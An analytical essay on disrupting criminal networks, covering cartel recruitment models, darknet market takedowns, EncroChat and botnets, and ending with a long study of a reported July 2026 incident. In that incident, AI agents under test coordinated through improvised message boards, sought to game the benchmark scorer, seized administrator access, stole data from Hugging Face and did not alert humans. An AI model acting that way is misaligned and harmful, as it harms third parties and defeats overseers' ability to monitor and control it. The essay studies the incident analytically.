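A cartel that survives its leader's death still has to replace the members it loses to prison and violence. Security forces allegedly found records at El Mencho's cabin showing that low-level members earned as little as $140 a week, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Rafael Prieto-Curiel, a mathematician, says such jobs pay at least 50% more than the minimum wage.

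Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, tried to estimate how many people the cartels employ. Nobody can count them directly, so the researchers worked backwards from the number who die or go to prison. For each of 150 cartels, they assumed that

change in membership = ρC_i − ηC_i/C − θ Σ C_i C_j S_ij − ωC_i²

Here C_i is the size of cartel i and C is the size of all cartels combined. The four terms are:

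- recruitment, which is proportional to the cartel's size
- arrests, which remove a fixed number of people a week, shared among cartels by size
- deaths in fights with other cartels, which depend on the sizes of both sides, the number of states where they fight and the cartel's alliances
- dropouts and internal instability, which affect large cartels most

The researchers assumed that 10% of homicide victims and missing people, and 5% of people sent to prison, were cartel members. They looked for the values that best reproduced those losses from 2012 onwards, and estimated that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022. By their estimate, the cartels recruited about 19,300 people in 2021, lost 6,500 to conflict and 5,700 to prison, and so grew by roughly 7,000.

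### More arrests or fewer recruits

The researchers used the model to project cartel deaths and membership to 2027. The last two columns below compare each policy with the projection in which nothing changes.

| Scenario | Deaths, 2022–2027 | Members, 2022–2027 | Deaths against no change | Members against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +40% | +26% | – | – |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% | 23% lower | 16% lower |
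| Recruitment halves | −25% | −11% | 46% lower | 29% lower |

According to the paper's abstract, increasing arrests "leads to a rise in homicides and cartel members", but this rise is relative to the 2022 level. The model predicts fewer deaths if arrests increase than if they don't.

Halving recruitment does better than doubling arrests partly because it is a bigger change. Doubling arrests removes about 5,700 more people a year, while halving recruitment keeps out about 9,700 a year at first. The model doesn't include the cost of either policy. Rojas (2023) objects in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law* that the model doesn't require a choice between them either. Doing both would reduce membership more than either alone, so the model does not support the words "the only way" in the title of the paper that presents it.

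The model is also a poor guide to the effects of removing leaders, because it treats all members as identical. In the model, killing El Mencho would reduce his cartel by one person out of about 31,000 and start no succession fight. When the researchers increased internal instability by 20% in the model, deaths fell by 5.4%. The equation no longer counts people who leave a cartel, but in Mexico they may form a new group and fight the old one.

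### Objections to the estimate

The figure of 175,000 depends heavily on the assumed shares of 10% and 5%. Prieto-Curiel called these shares an "educated guess" in a Los Angeles Times interview, *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels?* (2023). Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023), three US drug-policy researchers, showed that if both shares were twice as large, every cartel could be too, because halving θ and ω would leave the equation unchanged.

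Rojas similarly argues that deaths and arrests can show roughly how many people the cartels must recruit, but not how many members they have, because recruiting 1% of 100,000 people and 2% of 50,000 both bring in 1,000.

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues tested other assumptions by varying the number of cartel members killed and imprisoned by almost 20% in each direction, and got total memberships between 160,000 and 185,000. If size scaled with losses, the range would have been closer to 140,000–210,000. Caulkins and colleagues found the weak response puzzling and suggested that it might come from indirect assumptions, such as each cartel's initial size.

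This problem affects the policy comparison less than the headcount. If both shares are wrong by the same factor, the equation keeps the same form and the percentages in the table do not change. But if the share of deaths is correct and cartel members make up 10% of people sent to prison instead of 5%, doubling arrests would remove twice as many members as the model assumes and would look considerably better.

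Benjamin Smith, a historian of the Mexican drug trade, told the Los Angeles Times that the model leaves out police officers and politicians on cartel payrolls, and that homicide and prison figures are a weak basis for it in a country where few murderers go to jail. Mexico News Daily reported that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador also rejected the estimate but gave no conclusive evidence.

A more serious problem for recruitment policy is that cartels could raise pay. Caulkins and colleagues calculate that a 1% rise in US retail drug prices could bring in $1.5 billion a year, or more than $8,500 for each of 175,000 members, which is almost Mexico's average output per person. Offering young men slightly better legal jobs might therefore only raise the cartels' wage bill. The critics knew of no lucrative drug business that had gone unexploited for lack of workers in general, though they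 did know that a shortage of chemists who could make LSD in large amounts had held back that trade around 2000, after some major producers had closed.

*Reducing Cartel Violence* (2025) adds cost, which the 2023 model left out, by modelling how to divide a budget between security and social programmes. It finds that Mexico's current division is close to optimal but that the total is too small to reduce violence substantially. It puts the annual cost of the largest cartel at over $19 billion, 2.5 times what the government invests in science and technology. On this model, moving money from arrests to programmes that prevent recruitment would achieve little unless the government also spent much more.

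## Online drug markets, encrypted phones and botnets: attacking shared infrastructure

Mexican security forces could only remove people from the cartels. Some criminal networks also depend on a shared service that police can shut down instead, such as a website where drug dealers find customers, an encrypted phone system or a server that controls infected computers. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on a shared message board.

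Closing a platform does a lot of damage at once. If nine people know each other only through one website, closing it disconnects all 36 pairs, whereas arresting X disconnected 24. But if all nine register on the same new site, every pair is reconnected. If only six do, 15 pairs are reconnected. In a large network, if a share q of the members moves to the same new site, about q² of the pairs can meet again, so a quarter of the pairs can if half the members move. How long the damage lasts depends on how many people end up in the same place and whether they trust each other there.

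### Removing vendors, buyers or ratings

A darknet market is a shopping site that people reach through software that hides their location. Vendors list drugs, buyers pay in cryptocurrency, and the parcels go by post. Buyers also leave public ratings, so researchers can see who bought from whom without needing a wiretap.

Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, used this record to study a market called Silk Road 3.1. They collected all 16,847 drug sales between its 7,126 buyers and 169 vendors in the 14 months after it opened in January 2017. A tenth of the vendors took part in 56% of the sales. When they deleted vendors and let nobody respond, as in the Mafia simulations, the market looked fragile. Deleting ten vendors left 20% of buyers without a supplier, and deleting 35% of vendors dismantled the network completely.

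They then let the remaining buyers respond. With the kind of model that Diviák and colleagues used on the Dutch jihadists, they estimated from the real sales what attracts a buyer to a vendor, and gave simulated buyers the same preferences. Each buyer compares the possible purchases by a score

f = Σ β_k s_k

where each s_k is a feature of the network after the purchase, such as the vendor's total of ratings, and β_k is the weight that real buyers seemed to give it. He tends to choose the purchase that raises the score most, and can also buy nothing. The weight on ratings was 0.0005 per point, so 1,000 extra points raise the odds of choosing a vendor by about 65%, since e^0.5 is 1.65.

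Duxbury and Haynie tried three kinds of attack at four strengths (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and ran each combination 100 times. The table gives the results at 20% strength.

| Attack | What it does at 20% | Change in drug sales |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Deletes the best-connected fifth of vendors, about 34 people | No significant change |
| Weak-link | Deletes the least-connected fifth of buyers, about 1,425 people | −13.2% |
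| Signal | Cuts every vendor's ratings by a fifth | −13.1% |

Removing 34 of the biggest vendors made no clear difference to sales, because buyers switched to other vendors. The targeted attack began to cut sales sharply at 40% strength, and at higher strengths it cut them more than the other two attacks. In this simulation, police who can arrest only a few vendors would therefore do better to undermine the ratings.

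Equal percentages here involve very unequal amounts of work. Arresting 1,425 occasional buyers to prevent about 750 sales would be a poor use of detectives, and anybody who can arrest that many people could probably find 70 vendors. Posting fake reviews takes less work than making arrests. Duxbury and Haynie also rank the weak-link attack first overall, with an average of 2,404 sales prevented against 611 for the targeted attack. This ranking is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which the weak-link attack prevented about 750 more sales than the targeted attack at the lowest strength and fewer at higher strengths.

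After the attacks, simulated buyers bought less often and kept to vendors with good reputations. Duxbury and Haynie call this caution and note that it makes the market easier to attack again, because more of the trade then depends on a few well-known vendors. The buyers' preferences stayed fixed, however, so the simulation leaves out fear of arrest. It also includes only one market, so a buyer who gives up on Silk Road 3.1 counts as deterred, although a real one might go to a competitor.

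Real arrests on a dark web forum also did little structural damage. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) examines a child abuse forum that Brazil's Federal Police raided between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4% of its users shared relevant content, and police would have had to target about 60% of that core to break the network apart. The actual arrests had much the same effect as removing people at random. The network links users who viewed the same topics, so a popular topic connects its readers to one another much as a Mafia meeting connects those who attend.

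### Operation Onymous and the dealers who disappeared

Closing the site avoids that problem. In November 2014, police from 17 countries seized several dark web markets in Operation Onymous, including Silk Road 2.0, Hydra and Cloud Nine. Two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed open. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) compared activity on these five sites in the 41 weeks up to the operation and the 21 weeks after it, using the number of buyers' reviews to measure sales.

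Sales fell for about two months, even on the two markets that police had not touched, then recovered and soon appeared to be twice as high as before the operation. Prices hardly moved. The weekly number of new dealers took about two months to recover. The recovery time for active dealers is less clear. The paper's discussion says their number had almost recovered within a month, but its results place the recovery near the end of the data, in March 2015.

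Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also checked which dealers were still selling on Agora or Evolution after the operation.

| Where the dealer sold before | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Dealers who already had an account on a surviving market lost little, so a second account protects well against a closure. Over 90% of those without one seem to have vanished. They may have stopped selling, moved to the street, gone to a smaller site or come back under a new name. The method could match names that differed by a few characters, but it could not link a dealer to a completely new name. The total recovered even though most of the displaced dealers did not visibly return, and we cannot tell from the data how many of the newcomers were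 the same people.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni conclude that buyers responded to the risk by concentrating their purchases on fewer, trusted dealers, much as the simulated buyers did later. Their measure is weak evidence for this because they averaged the dealers' shares of sales on each market, and that average depends only on the number of dealers. With 1,000 active dealers it is always 0.1%, whether buyers spread their purchases evenly or all buy from the same ten people, and it rises whenever dealers leave. Better evidence is that sales fell less than the number of dealers did, so the remaining dealers sold more on average.

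Their data were also patchy, since the collector's software captured only part of each site at irregular intervals. A second study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, used a wider dataset of almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. It estimates that the markets lost 627 vendors because of Onymous and 910 because of the closure of Evolution, then the largest market. Police did not shut down Evolution, so a market that fails by itself can do as much damage as a seizure. Dealers and buyers on these sites have been losing platforms for years.

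### The market that police ran for 27 days

In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, an online market whose servers they had found, after its administrators were arrested in Germany. On 4 or 5 July, the FBI took down AlphaBay, a much larger market, and kept quiet about its part in the closure. Many of AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where police had switched off the encryption of private messages and could read customers' addresses. Police closed Hansa on 20 July and announced that they had controlled it for 27 days. *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that police watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses.

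An ordinary seizure closes a market, but vendors keep their reputations. Each vendor has a username and a cryptographic (PGP) key, which lets him sign messages so that anyone can check they come from the same person. He can take both to another market, where old customers will recognise him. After the Hansa operation, the same name and key might have led police to him.

Suppose a vendor's old name would bring him an extra €30,000 over the next year, and he would regard an arrest as a loss of €600,000. He should keep the name only if he thinks the chance that it leads to his arrest is below 5%. After an ordinary market closure, he might put the risk at 1% and keep the name. After learning that police had been reading his messages, he might put it at 10% and start again under a new one. Buyers face the same problem, because a well-rated vendor or a helpful administrator on the next site could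 be a police officer.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, looked for this reaction on Dream Market, which became the leading market after the operation. New registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. Between 1 July and 1 September, 220 new vendors registered. The researchers searched for their names and keys on other markets and found earlier activity for 131 of them. About 50% of the 220 had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both, while the other 40% had no earlier activity that the search could find. (The article's text puts AlphaBay's share at 40%, but only 50% fits the count of 131.)

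Of the 131, two thirds kept both their name and their key. The rest changed one or both, giving up some of their reputation. After Hansa closed, the flow of recognisable AlphaBay vendors to Dream levelled off, while the number of vendors without a history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suggest that many of these were old vendors who had abandoned their identities. A few had tried to do so but could still be linked to their old identities, for example because they registered the new key with the old email address.

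The evidence for the timing is good, but the cause is less certain. Hansa was a small market, so few of its vendors would have appeared on Dream in any case. The study does not report how many new vendors on Dream lacked a history before the operation, and some of the 40% may have been beginners. The FBI also announced its seizure of AlphaBay on the day Dutch police revealed their control of Hansa. Until then, AlphaBay's users could have believed that its administrators had run off with their money, as the owners of such markets often do. Vendors might have changed their identities when they learned that police held AlphaBay's servers, even without the Hansa operation.

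Chua (2021) used the two stages of the operation to separate these effects, and measured trust by how much more a vendor earns from a good reputation, which should increase if buyers trust strangers less. Chua found that police impersonation raised the value of a reputation significantly, while conventional closures did not. This supports the idea that secretly running a market does a kind of damage that closing it does not. A drawback is that the established vendors who stay in business gain customers. If Duxbury and Haynie are right, police should arrest those vendors next, while the market depends on them most.

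### Archetyp, Crimenetwork and the arrests that came later

Ladegaard, a sociologist, found that the markets widely adopted systems for verifying vendors' identities after a major police operation, which made it easier for vendors to move and keep their reputations. In *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues followed 979 vendor names across 17 markets before and after police seized the site DarkMarket in the winter of 2020–21. Vendors who used several markets or moved between them connected nearly all of the sites. The seizure left this pattern largely unchanged, and vendors moved to markets that other vendors had moved to before. If such movements are predictable, police can prepare the next site before they close the current one, as they did with Hansa.

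In June 2025, police closed Archetyp, a drug market that had lasted more than five years. It had over 600,000 users and at least €250 million in sales, according to Help Net Security's *Police shut down long-running dark web drug market* (2025). Police arrested its administrator in Barcelona and took action against one moderator and six of its top vendors. The closure was a serious loss for the network, but six of its thousands of vendors is a far smaller share than the 20% whose removal made no clear difference in Duxbury and Haynie's simulation.

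Fares's *An archetypal drug market* uses posts on dark web forums to describe the recovery. Within hours, vendors were contacting customers again and proving their identities with signed messages. Many moved to two other markets, Abacus and TorZon. The rush overloaded Abacus, which disappeared within weeks, probably with its users' money. Fraudsters also set up a fake "Archetyp V2" and impersonated known vendors. Fares gives no figures for sales before and after, so the account doesn't show how much of the trade survived.

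Fares recommends that police attack the means of recovery, such as the forum Dread, where Archetyp's users gathered, and the signed proofs of identity. Dread is a plausible target because it is also a shared platform, though users would presumably replace it as they replace markets. Police cannot close down PGP, the software used to sign the proofs, because anyone can run it. They can make its signatures less reassuring, because a signature proves only that the writer has the vendor's key, and police who have seized the vendor's computer may have it too.

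Arresting the administrator does not prevent a relaunch either. German police closed the marketplace Crimenetwork in December 2024 and arrested the man who ran it. A few days later, police say, another man built new infrastructure under the same name. Police closed the new version in May 2026 and arrested its suspected operator in Mallorca. Help Net Security's *Police take down relaunched criminal marketplace with 22,000 users* (2026) reports that by then it had more than 22,000 users and over 100 vendors, and had earned more than €3.6 million in fees. Police secured about €194,000, equal to some 5% of those fees. Keeping the name probably helped the relaunch, since it made the new site easier for former users to find.

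A closed market can still lead to arrests much later. In Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, police in 14 countries arrested 354 people who had traded on five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp (Help Net Security, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*, 2026). Investigators used data from seized platforms to identify the people behind the accounts, according to El Cronista's *Dark web crackdown*. Police who seize a market's servers can therefore shut down the site and also pursue its users.

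Arrests still reach only a small share of users. Archetyp had about 1,700 users for each person arrested, although most were presumably buyers and police had reason to concentrate on large vendors. Europol, the EU's police agency, said in its 2026 assessment of online crime that new platforms quickly replace closed ones and that markets are splitting into sites that each specialise in one kind of crime. Seizing a specialised site exposes fewer people. Its users may also have to keep accounts on several sites, which the Onymous data suggest is good protection.

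### EncroChat and the suppliers who carried on

EncroChat's users shared a platform for a different reason. The company sold encrypted phones, which many drug traffickers used to arrange shipments with people they already worked with. In 2020 French police got into the system and collected users' messages for weeks before the company noticed. Like the Dutch police on Hansa, they gained more by keeping the channel open than they would have by closing it.

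*The Paradox of Intervention* describes Venetic, the British operation that used the messages, as a joint effort with French and Dutch police that led to more than 800 arrests. That is about seven times the number of people in the Montreal ring. Yet Dutch authorities reported very large drug seizures in Rotterdam a few months later, and British drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels.

These are signs that supply recovered, but they don't measure how much of it the operation had stopped. Large seizures in Rotterdam could mean that traffickers were importing more cocaine, or that police had learned from EncroChat where to look. The figures also don't show who supplied the drugs afterwards. The arrested traffickers' partners may have found replacements, as in the cannabis simulation, or competitors may have taken over their customers without any network repairing itself.

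Losing the encrypted phones probably did little lasting harm to communication, because traffickers who have met in person can buy other phones. A darknet vendor and his customer may know only each other's usernames, so they cannot find each other without a shared site or a signed message. The main damage to the traffickers came from what their messages revealed, and it affected the people police could identify and arrest. Suppliers outside the reach of the police could sell to whoever was left.

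### Emotet, StealC and machines that need no trust

A botnet is a network of infected computers that receive commands from servers run by criminals. It resembles the star in the earlier comparison of secret networks, because seizing all the servers cuts off those commands. Unlike people in a criminal network, the machines don't check reputations or fear arrest. They follow commands from any server their software accepts, so an operator with a spare server can restore contact with thousands of machines at once. Police therefore have to seize every server, and the internet addresses that lead to them, at nearly the same time.

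In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. That April, they used the servers to send out an update that removed Emotet from the infected machines. By November it had returned, because another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot already controlled. Enough of Emotet's operators were still free, and they still had the program and a way to spread it. Permanent damage would have required arresting those people, or at least cutting off the other botnets that could help them restart.

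Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024, targets many of these services at once. By mid-November 2026 it had disabled 17 kinds of malware, produced 47 arrest warrants and secured or frozen more than €270 million, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. Attacking several services together should make it harder for one to rebuild another, the way TrickBot rebuilt Emotet.

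Customers can still switch to services that police have missed. In November 2025, Operation Endgame took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers, some of them belonging to Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords. Rhadamanthys had become one of the leading password stealers since an earlier phase of Endgame disrupted its competitors, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. AlphaBay's closure similarly sent vendors to Dream Market.

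StealC, another password thief, is the clearest recent case of recovery. In June 2026, the campaign took action against 326 servers and 142 domains used by StealC and two other malware networks, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting 'cybercrime-as-a-service' networks*. StealC's operators changed their infrastructure and started again. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that StealC lost 102 servers when police struck again between 9 and 11 November. The June total covers three networks, so the rebuilt StealC cannot be compared in size with the original.

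Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026) reports that Europol's November statement mentioned no arrests. That leaves StealC's operators in much the same position as Emotet's after the 2021 seizure, unless one of the outstanding warrants leads to their arrest. This time, though, police also targeted a service the operators depended on. Much of the new StealC ran on servers rented from Virtualine/Omegatech, a "bulletproof" hosting company (one that ignores complaints about criminal customers), which German and Dutch police shut down in late October. Its other criminal customers had to move too, so the closure may have disrupted the wider trade more than the loss of StealC's servers alone. The operators can rent from another such company if they find one they trust, but after two raids in five months they have reason to wonder whether outsiders are reading the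 server logs.

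## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: an AI operation and its coordinators

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were copies of language models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The machines in a botnet only follow commands, but these agents also gave each other work, picked up jobs that others had dropped and, in one case, passed their notes to a successor.

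OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many had tasks that were probably impossible. While searching for another way to pass, some found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used.

Two accounts of the incident came out on August 26, 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed who worked with whom from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other account, a technical report by OpenAI, covers a longer period.

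### Who was in the network

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 of them had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

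The 1,200 were not a random sample of the agents. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks (22% of the total) that no model had ever solved. Unlike many drug traffickers, these agents had no history together, but they had the same kind of problem and nearly the same training.

The records are far better than a police file, because Wijk and colleagues could often see who wrote a message, who read it and what the reader did next. They judged an agent's influence by the assignments it gave and how much its messages changed what others did, rather than by degree or betweenness.

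Betweenness would be of little use here because every agent on the board could read what the others posted. Stopping a coordinator could not split the network, only make the work less organised.

### The founder and its duplicate

At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a message board with a request for help. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, and the new board soon overtook it.

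About ten hours after the founder's first message, another agent with the same task found the board. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], with the bracket replacing part of the name that OpenAI withheld. It had a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for longer, and it asked the founder for its notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, the new agent decided to skip a check that the founder had already made.

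Human brokers can rarely hand over their position so completely. The Cicala group, for example, lost suppliers and trucks along with N3. The founder had contributed mostly text, which any agent could read and use within minutes. The successor also didn't need an introduction to the other agents, because the board was open to anyone who found it.

However, the founder chose to hand over its work and kept running for at least part of that day. The handover shows that a coordinator can prepare a replacement, but not how the agents would have coped if the founder had stopped without warning.

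### How much the successor controlled

The successor sent hundreds of assignments. At its peak on July 9, it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board, and other agents sent the rest. By July 11 its share had fallen to about 5%, because it was doing less and other coordinators were doing more. Wijk and colleagues consider these shares uncertain, since they compare counts made by two different methods.

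The successor's share of assignments understates its reach, because agents that received work often passed some of it on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the successor, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share of all agents could be from about 17% to 48%.

One project shows how this chain worked. On July 9, an agent called 49903 suggested a way to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks, which could only work if agents reported back at the very end of their runs. Several agents tried it, and then interest faded. Their reports were still on the board, so the successor coordinator read them and revived the project. It put three agents in charge, one after another, and they recruited agents that were close to the end of their budgets. On July 11, one of these recruits obtained part of the information.

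On the morning of July 9, the founder asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. An agent called 38148c took up the search, probably at the request of another agent, MARB051, and found working logins on July 10. The next morning it found a way to extract private data. After a second agent reproduced and posted the method, MARB051 set up an area of the board for the attack on Hugging Face, and hundreds of agents switched to it. The successor sent some assignments but was not one of the attack's main coordinators.

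| Coordinator | Date | Work it organised |
|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 (the founder) | July 8–9 | Started the main board; prompted the search for Hugging Face logins |
| PHASEONE[big] (the successor) | From July 9 | Ways to pass the test without solving the tasks |
| MARB051 | July 11 | A place on the board for the Hugging Face attack |
| JAN183411 and LILY | July 11 | Dividing the attack into parts and assigning agents to them |
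| CDA23 | July 13 | Taking control of Artifactory, and probably what remained of the Hugging Face attack |

JAN183411 became a leading coordinator only after it ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of July 11. A list of coordinators drawn up on July 9 would have put the successor at or near the top and missed the agents that led the attack two days later. Police charts of the Montreal and Cicala networks could go out of date in a similar way, but over months.

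### Joining without orders

Coordinators may have mattered less to the attack than the number of assignments suggests. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
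| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If the tags are roughly right, most of these agents joined because of what they read on the board and how it related to their own tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined, most of them quickly. However, the researchers did not have time to check the tags closely, and an agent that started work because a project was popular might not have mentioned the coordinator who made it popular.

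Agents that were not coordinators could also stop other agents' plans. One agent proposed to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. 38148c, which had found the logins for the attack, objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the email was never sent. Agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to control shared files. In one team, the agent in charge of such a file went silent after the file disappeared. A teammate checked how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When the first agent returned, it thanked the teammate and went back to monitoring.

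That replacement was quick and orderly, but the rules did not always work so well. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Other agents overwrote shared files despite a HOLD.

The network also had no informers. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Police investigating a drug ring can hope that an arrested member will talk or that a frightened one will come forward, but OpenAI's staff had to find the operation from the traces it left.

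### The rebuild of July 6

The agents had used a message board before the one of July 8. Some agents had been leaving notes in Artifactory since May 12, during training and earlier tests. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists that decision among the missed warnings.

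Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator access. The responders took the system offline and replaced it with a new copy early on July 6, which erased every message on the old board. OpenAI paused several tests and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

Agents were communicating again by July 8. OpenAI dates the first entry on a new board to 16:01 that day, 63 hours after the rebuild but only about 19 hours after the first agents in METR's data started. The entry may have been a test by the founder, which had learned to create entries about seven hours before it asked for help at 23:00.

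The agents of July 8 soon built another board, although new runs had begun and they had none of the old messages. This recovery did not depend on survivors, unlike the recoveries of the simulated cannabis growers and the darknet vendors.

OpenAI attributes this to the model's training. The company had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some copies learned to improvise channels when they lacked it. Training then reinforced the habit. The research model was also trained while agents were using the first board. If this explanation is right, part of the network's ability to recover was in the model itself, so deleting messages could not remove it.

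Agents in the new tests started two boards separately within hours, and two agents independently had the idea of setting up a personal mailbox on the board. Both observations fit the idea that OpenAI's training contributed to the habit, but Wijk and colleagues also mention improvised boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so it may have other causes too.

The rebuild was also not meant to break up the network. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the significance of the agents' communication. Staff had removed a shared password and blocked the routes that had led to administrator access, but agents could still write entries that other agents could read.

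### The coordinators stop on July 12

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including large parts of two batches that had started at different times. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. They did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. All eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, including JAN183411, had stopped by early that day.

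The number of messages about Hugging Face then fell sharply. The remaining agents nevertheless went on attacking for another day, according to OpenAI's timeline:

- On the afternoon of July 12, they took more passwords and keys from Hugging Face's servers and moved a 731 MB private dataset to OpenAI's systems.
- Shortly before 23:00, they connected to Hugging Face's private company network.
- At 00:50 on July 13, they downloaded four private collections of source code.

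The source code therefore left Hugging Face about 23 hours after the mass stop. A defender who tracked only the number of messages would have thought the attack was nearly over. As in drug trafficking networks, a fall in communication is weak evidence that harm has fallen.

The agents that stopped may still have made this later work possible. Agents had taken the key to the company network on the evening of July 11, while the coordinators were running, so the survivors may have needed little direction because they already had access. The attack might also have gone much further if those agents had not stopped. A single timeline is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

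### The cut-off and a new coordinator

On July 13, Hugging Face revoked the agents' access and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have them removed from a customer's system they had been using as a base. Some of the remaining agents noticed their keys no longer worked. One decided to wait for the service to recover, and another told the board that its part of the attack was dead.

This ended the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents also took administrator access to the rebuilt Artifactory that morning. The cut-off may not have caused the change of target, because the agents had the means to attack Artifactory ready by 03:06. They waited until other agents signalled them to proceed, then attacked at 08:46.

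CDA23 was an important coordinator of this work. At around 07:00, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. CDA23 then announced that future go-ahead messages would need a cryptographic signature, which darknet vendors also use to prove their identity. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

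The agents therefore had an active coordinator and a new way to verify orders about 30 hours after the mass stop. Wijk and colleagues do not trace any handover to CDA23 from the eleven coordinators that had stopped, so it is unclear whether this was a fast recovery. CDA23 may have taken over part of the earlier coordinators' role, or it may have organised a different project that would have grown anyway.

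### What later agents found

METR's investigation covers events only up to July 13, but the copy of the board runs to July 19. The copy contains about 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments, and about 82,000 (7%) date from after July 13. In that period, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and also began to sign their messages.

On July 19, agents from a different internal model, working in a separate test, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator access. The founder had written its notes for a particular successor, but these agents could use the keys and code without a coordinator passing them on.

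An alert that day led OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On July 20, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked the test from running. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all the workloads it knew of from the research model's family, but on July 29 it found another copy still running.

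These measures went much further than the July 6 rebuild because they removed the tests and the model as well as the board. They stopped the coordinators along with everyone else, so they provide no evidence about coordinators in particular.

### Why the incident does not test removing coordinators

A fair test would be to stop a few agents chosen for their position in the network, leave the rest running, and compare the result with stopping the same number at random. None of the interruptions came close to this.

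| Interruption | Coordinators affected | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild, July 6 | Not identified | Messages erased, tests paused, new agents started, access rules changed |
| Mass stop, July 12 | All eleven leading coordinators of the attack | Many ordinary agents stopped at the same time |
| Cut-off, July 13 | None chosen | All agents lost access to Hugging Face |
| Shutdown, from July 19 | All | Tests, message areas, accounts and the model removed |

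The mass stop of July 12 comes closest to a targeted strike on the leadership, but it also stopped many other agents. Suppose 500 agents were active, each sending the same number of messages, and 300 of them were stopped, including the eleven coordinators. Traffic would fall by 60% even if losing the coordinators had no effect on the surviving agents. To measure the coordinators' effect, a researcher would need to know whether each surviving agent also did less than before.

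Even that comparison would be difficult, because the coordinators probably differed from the survivors in other ways. If the stop had hit 60% of agents at random, the chance of it hitting all eleven coordinators would be 0.6¹¹, or about 0.4%. At 90%, the chance would still be only 31%. So unless nearly all agents stopped, the coordinators were probably concentrated in the batches that ended, and those batches may have had different budgets or tasks.

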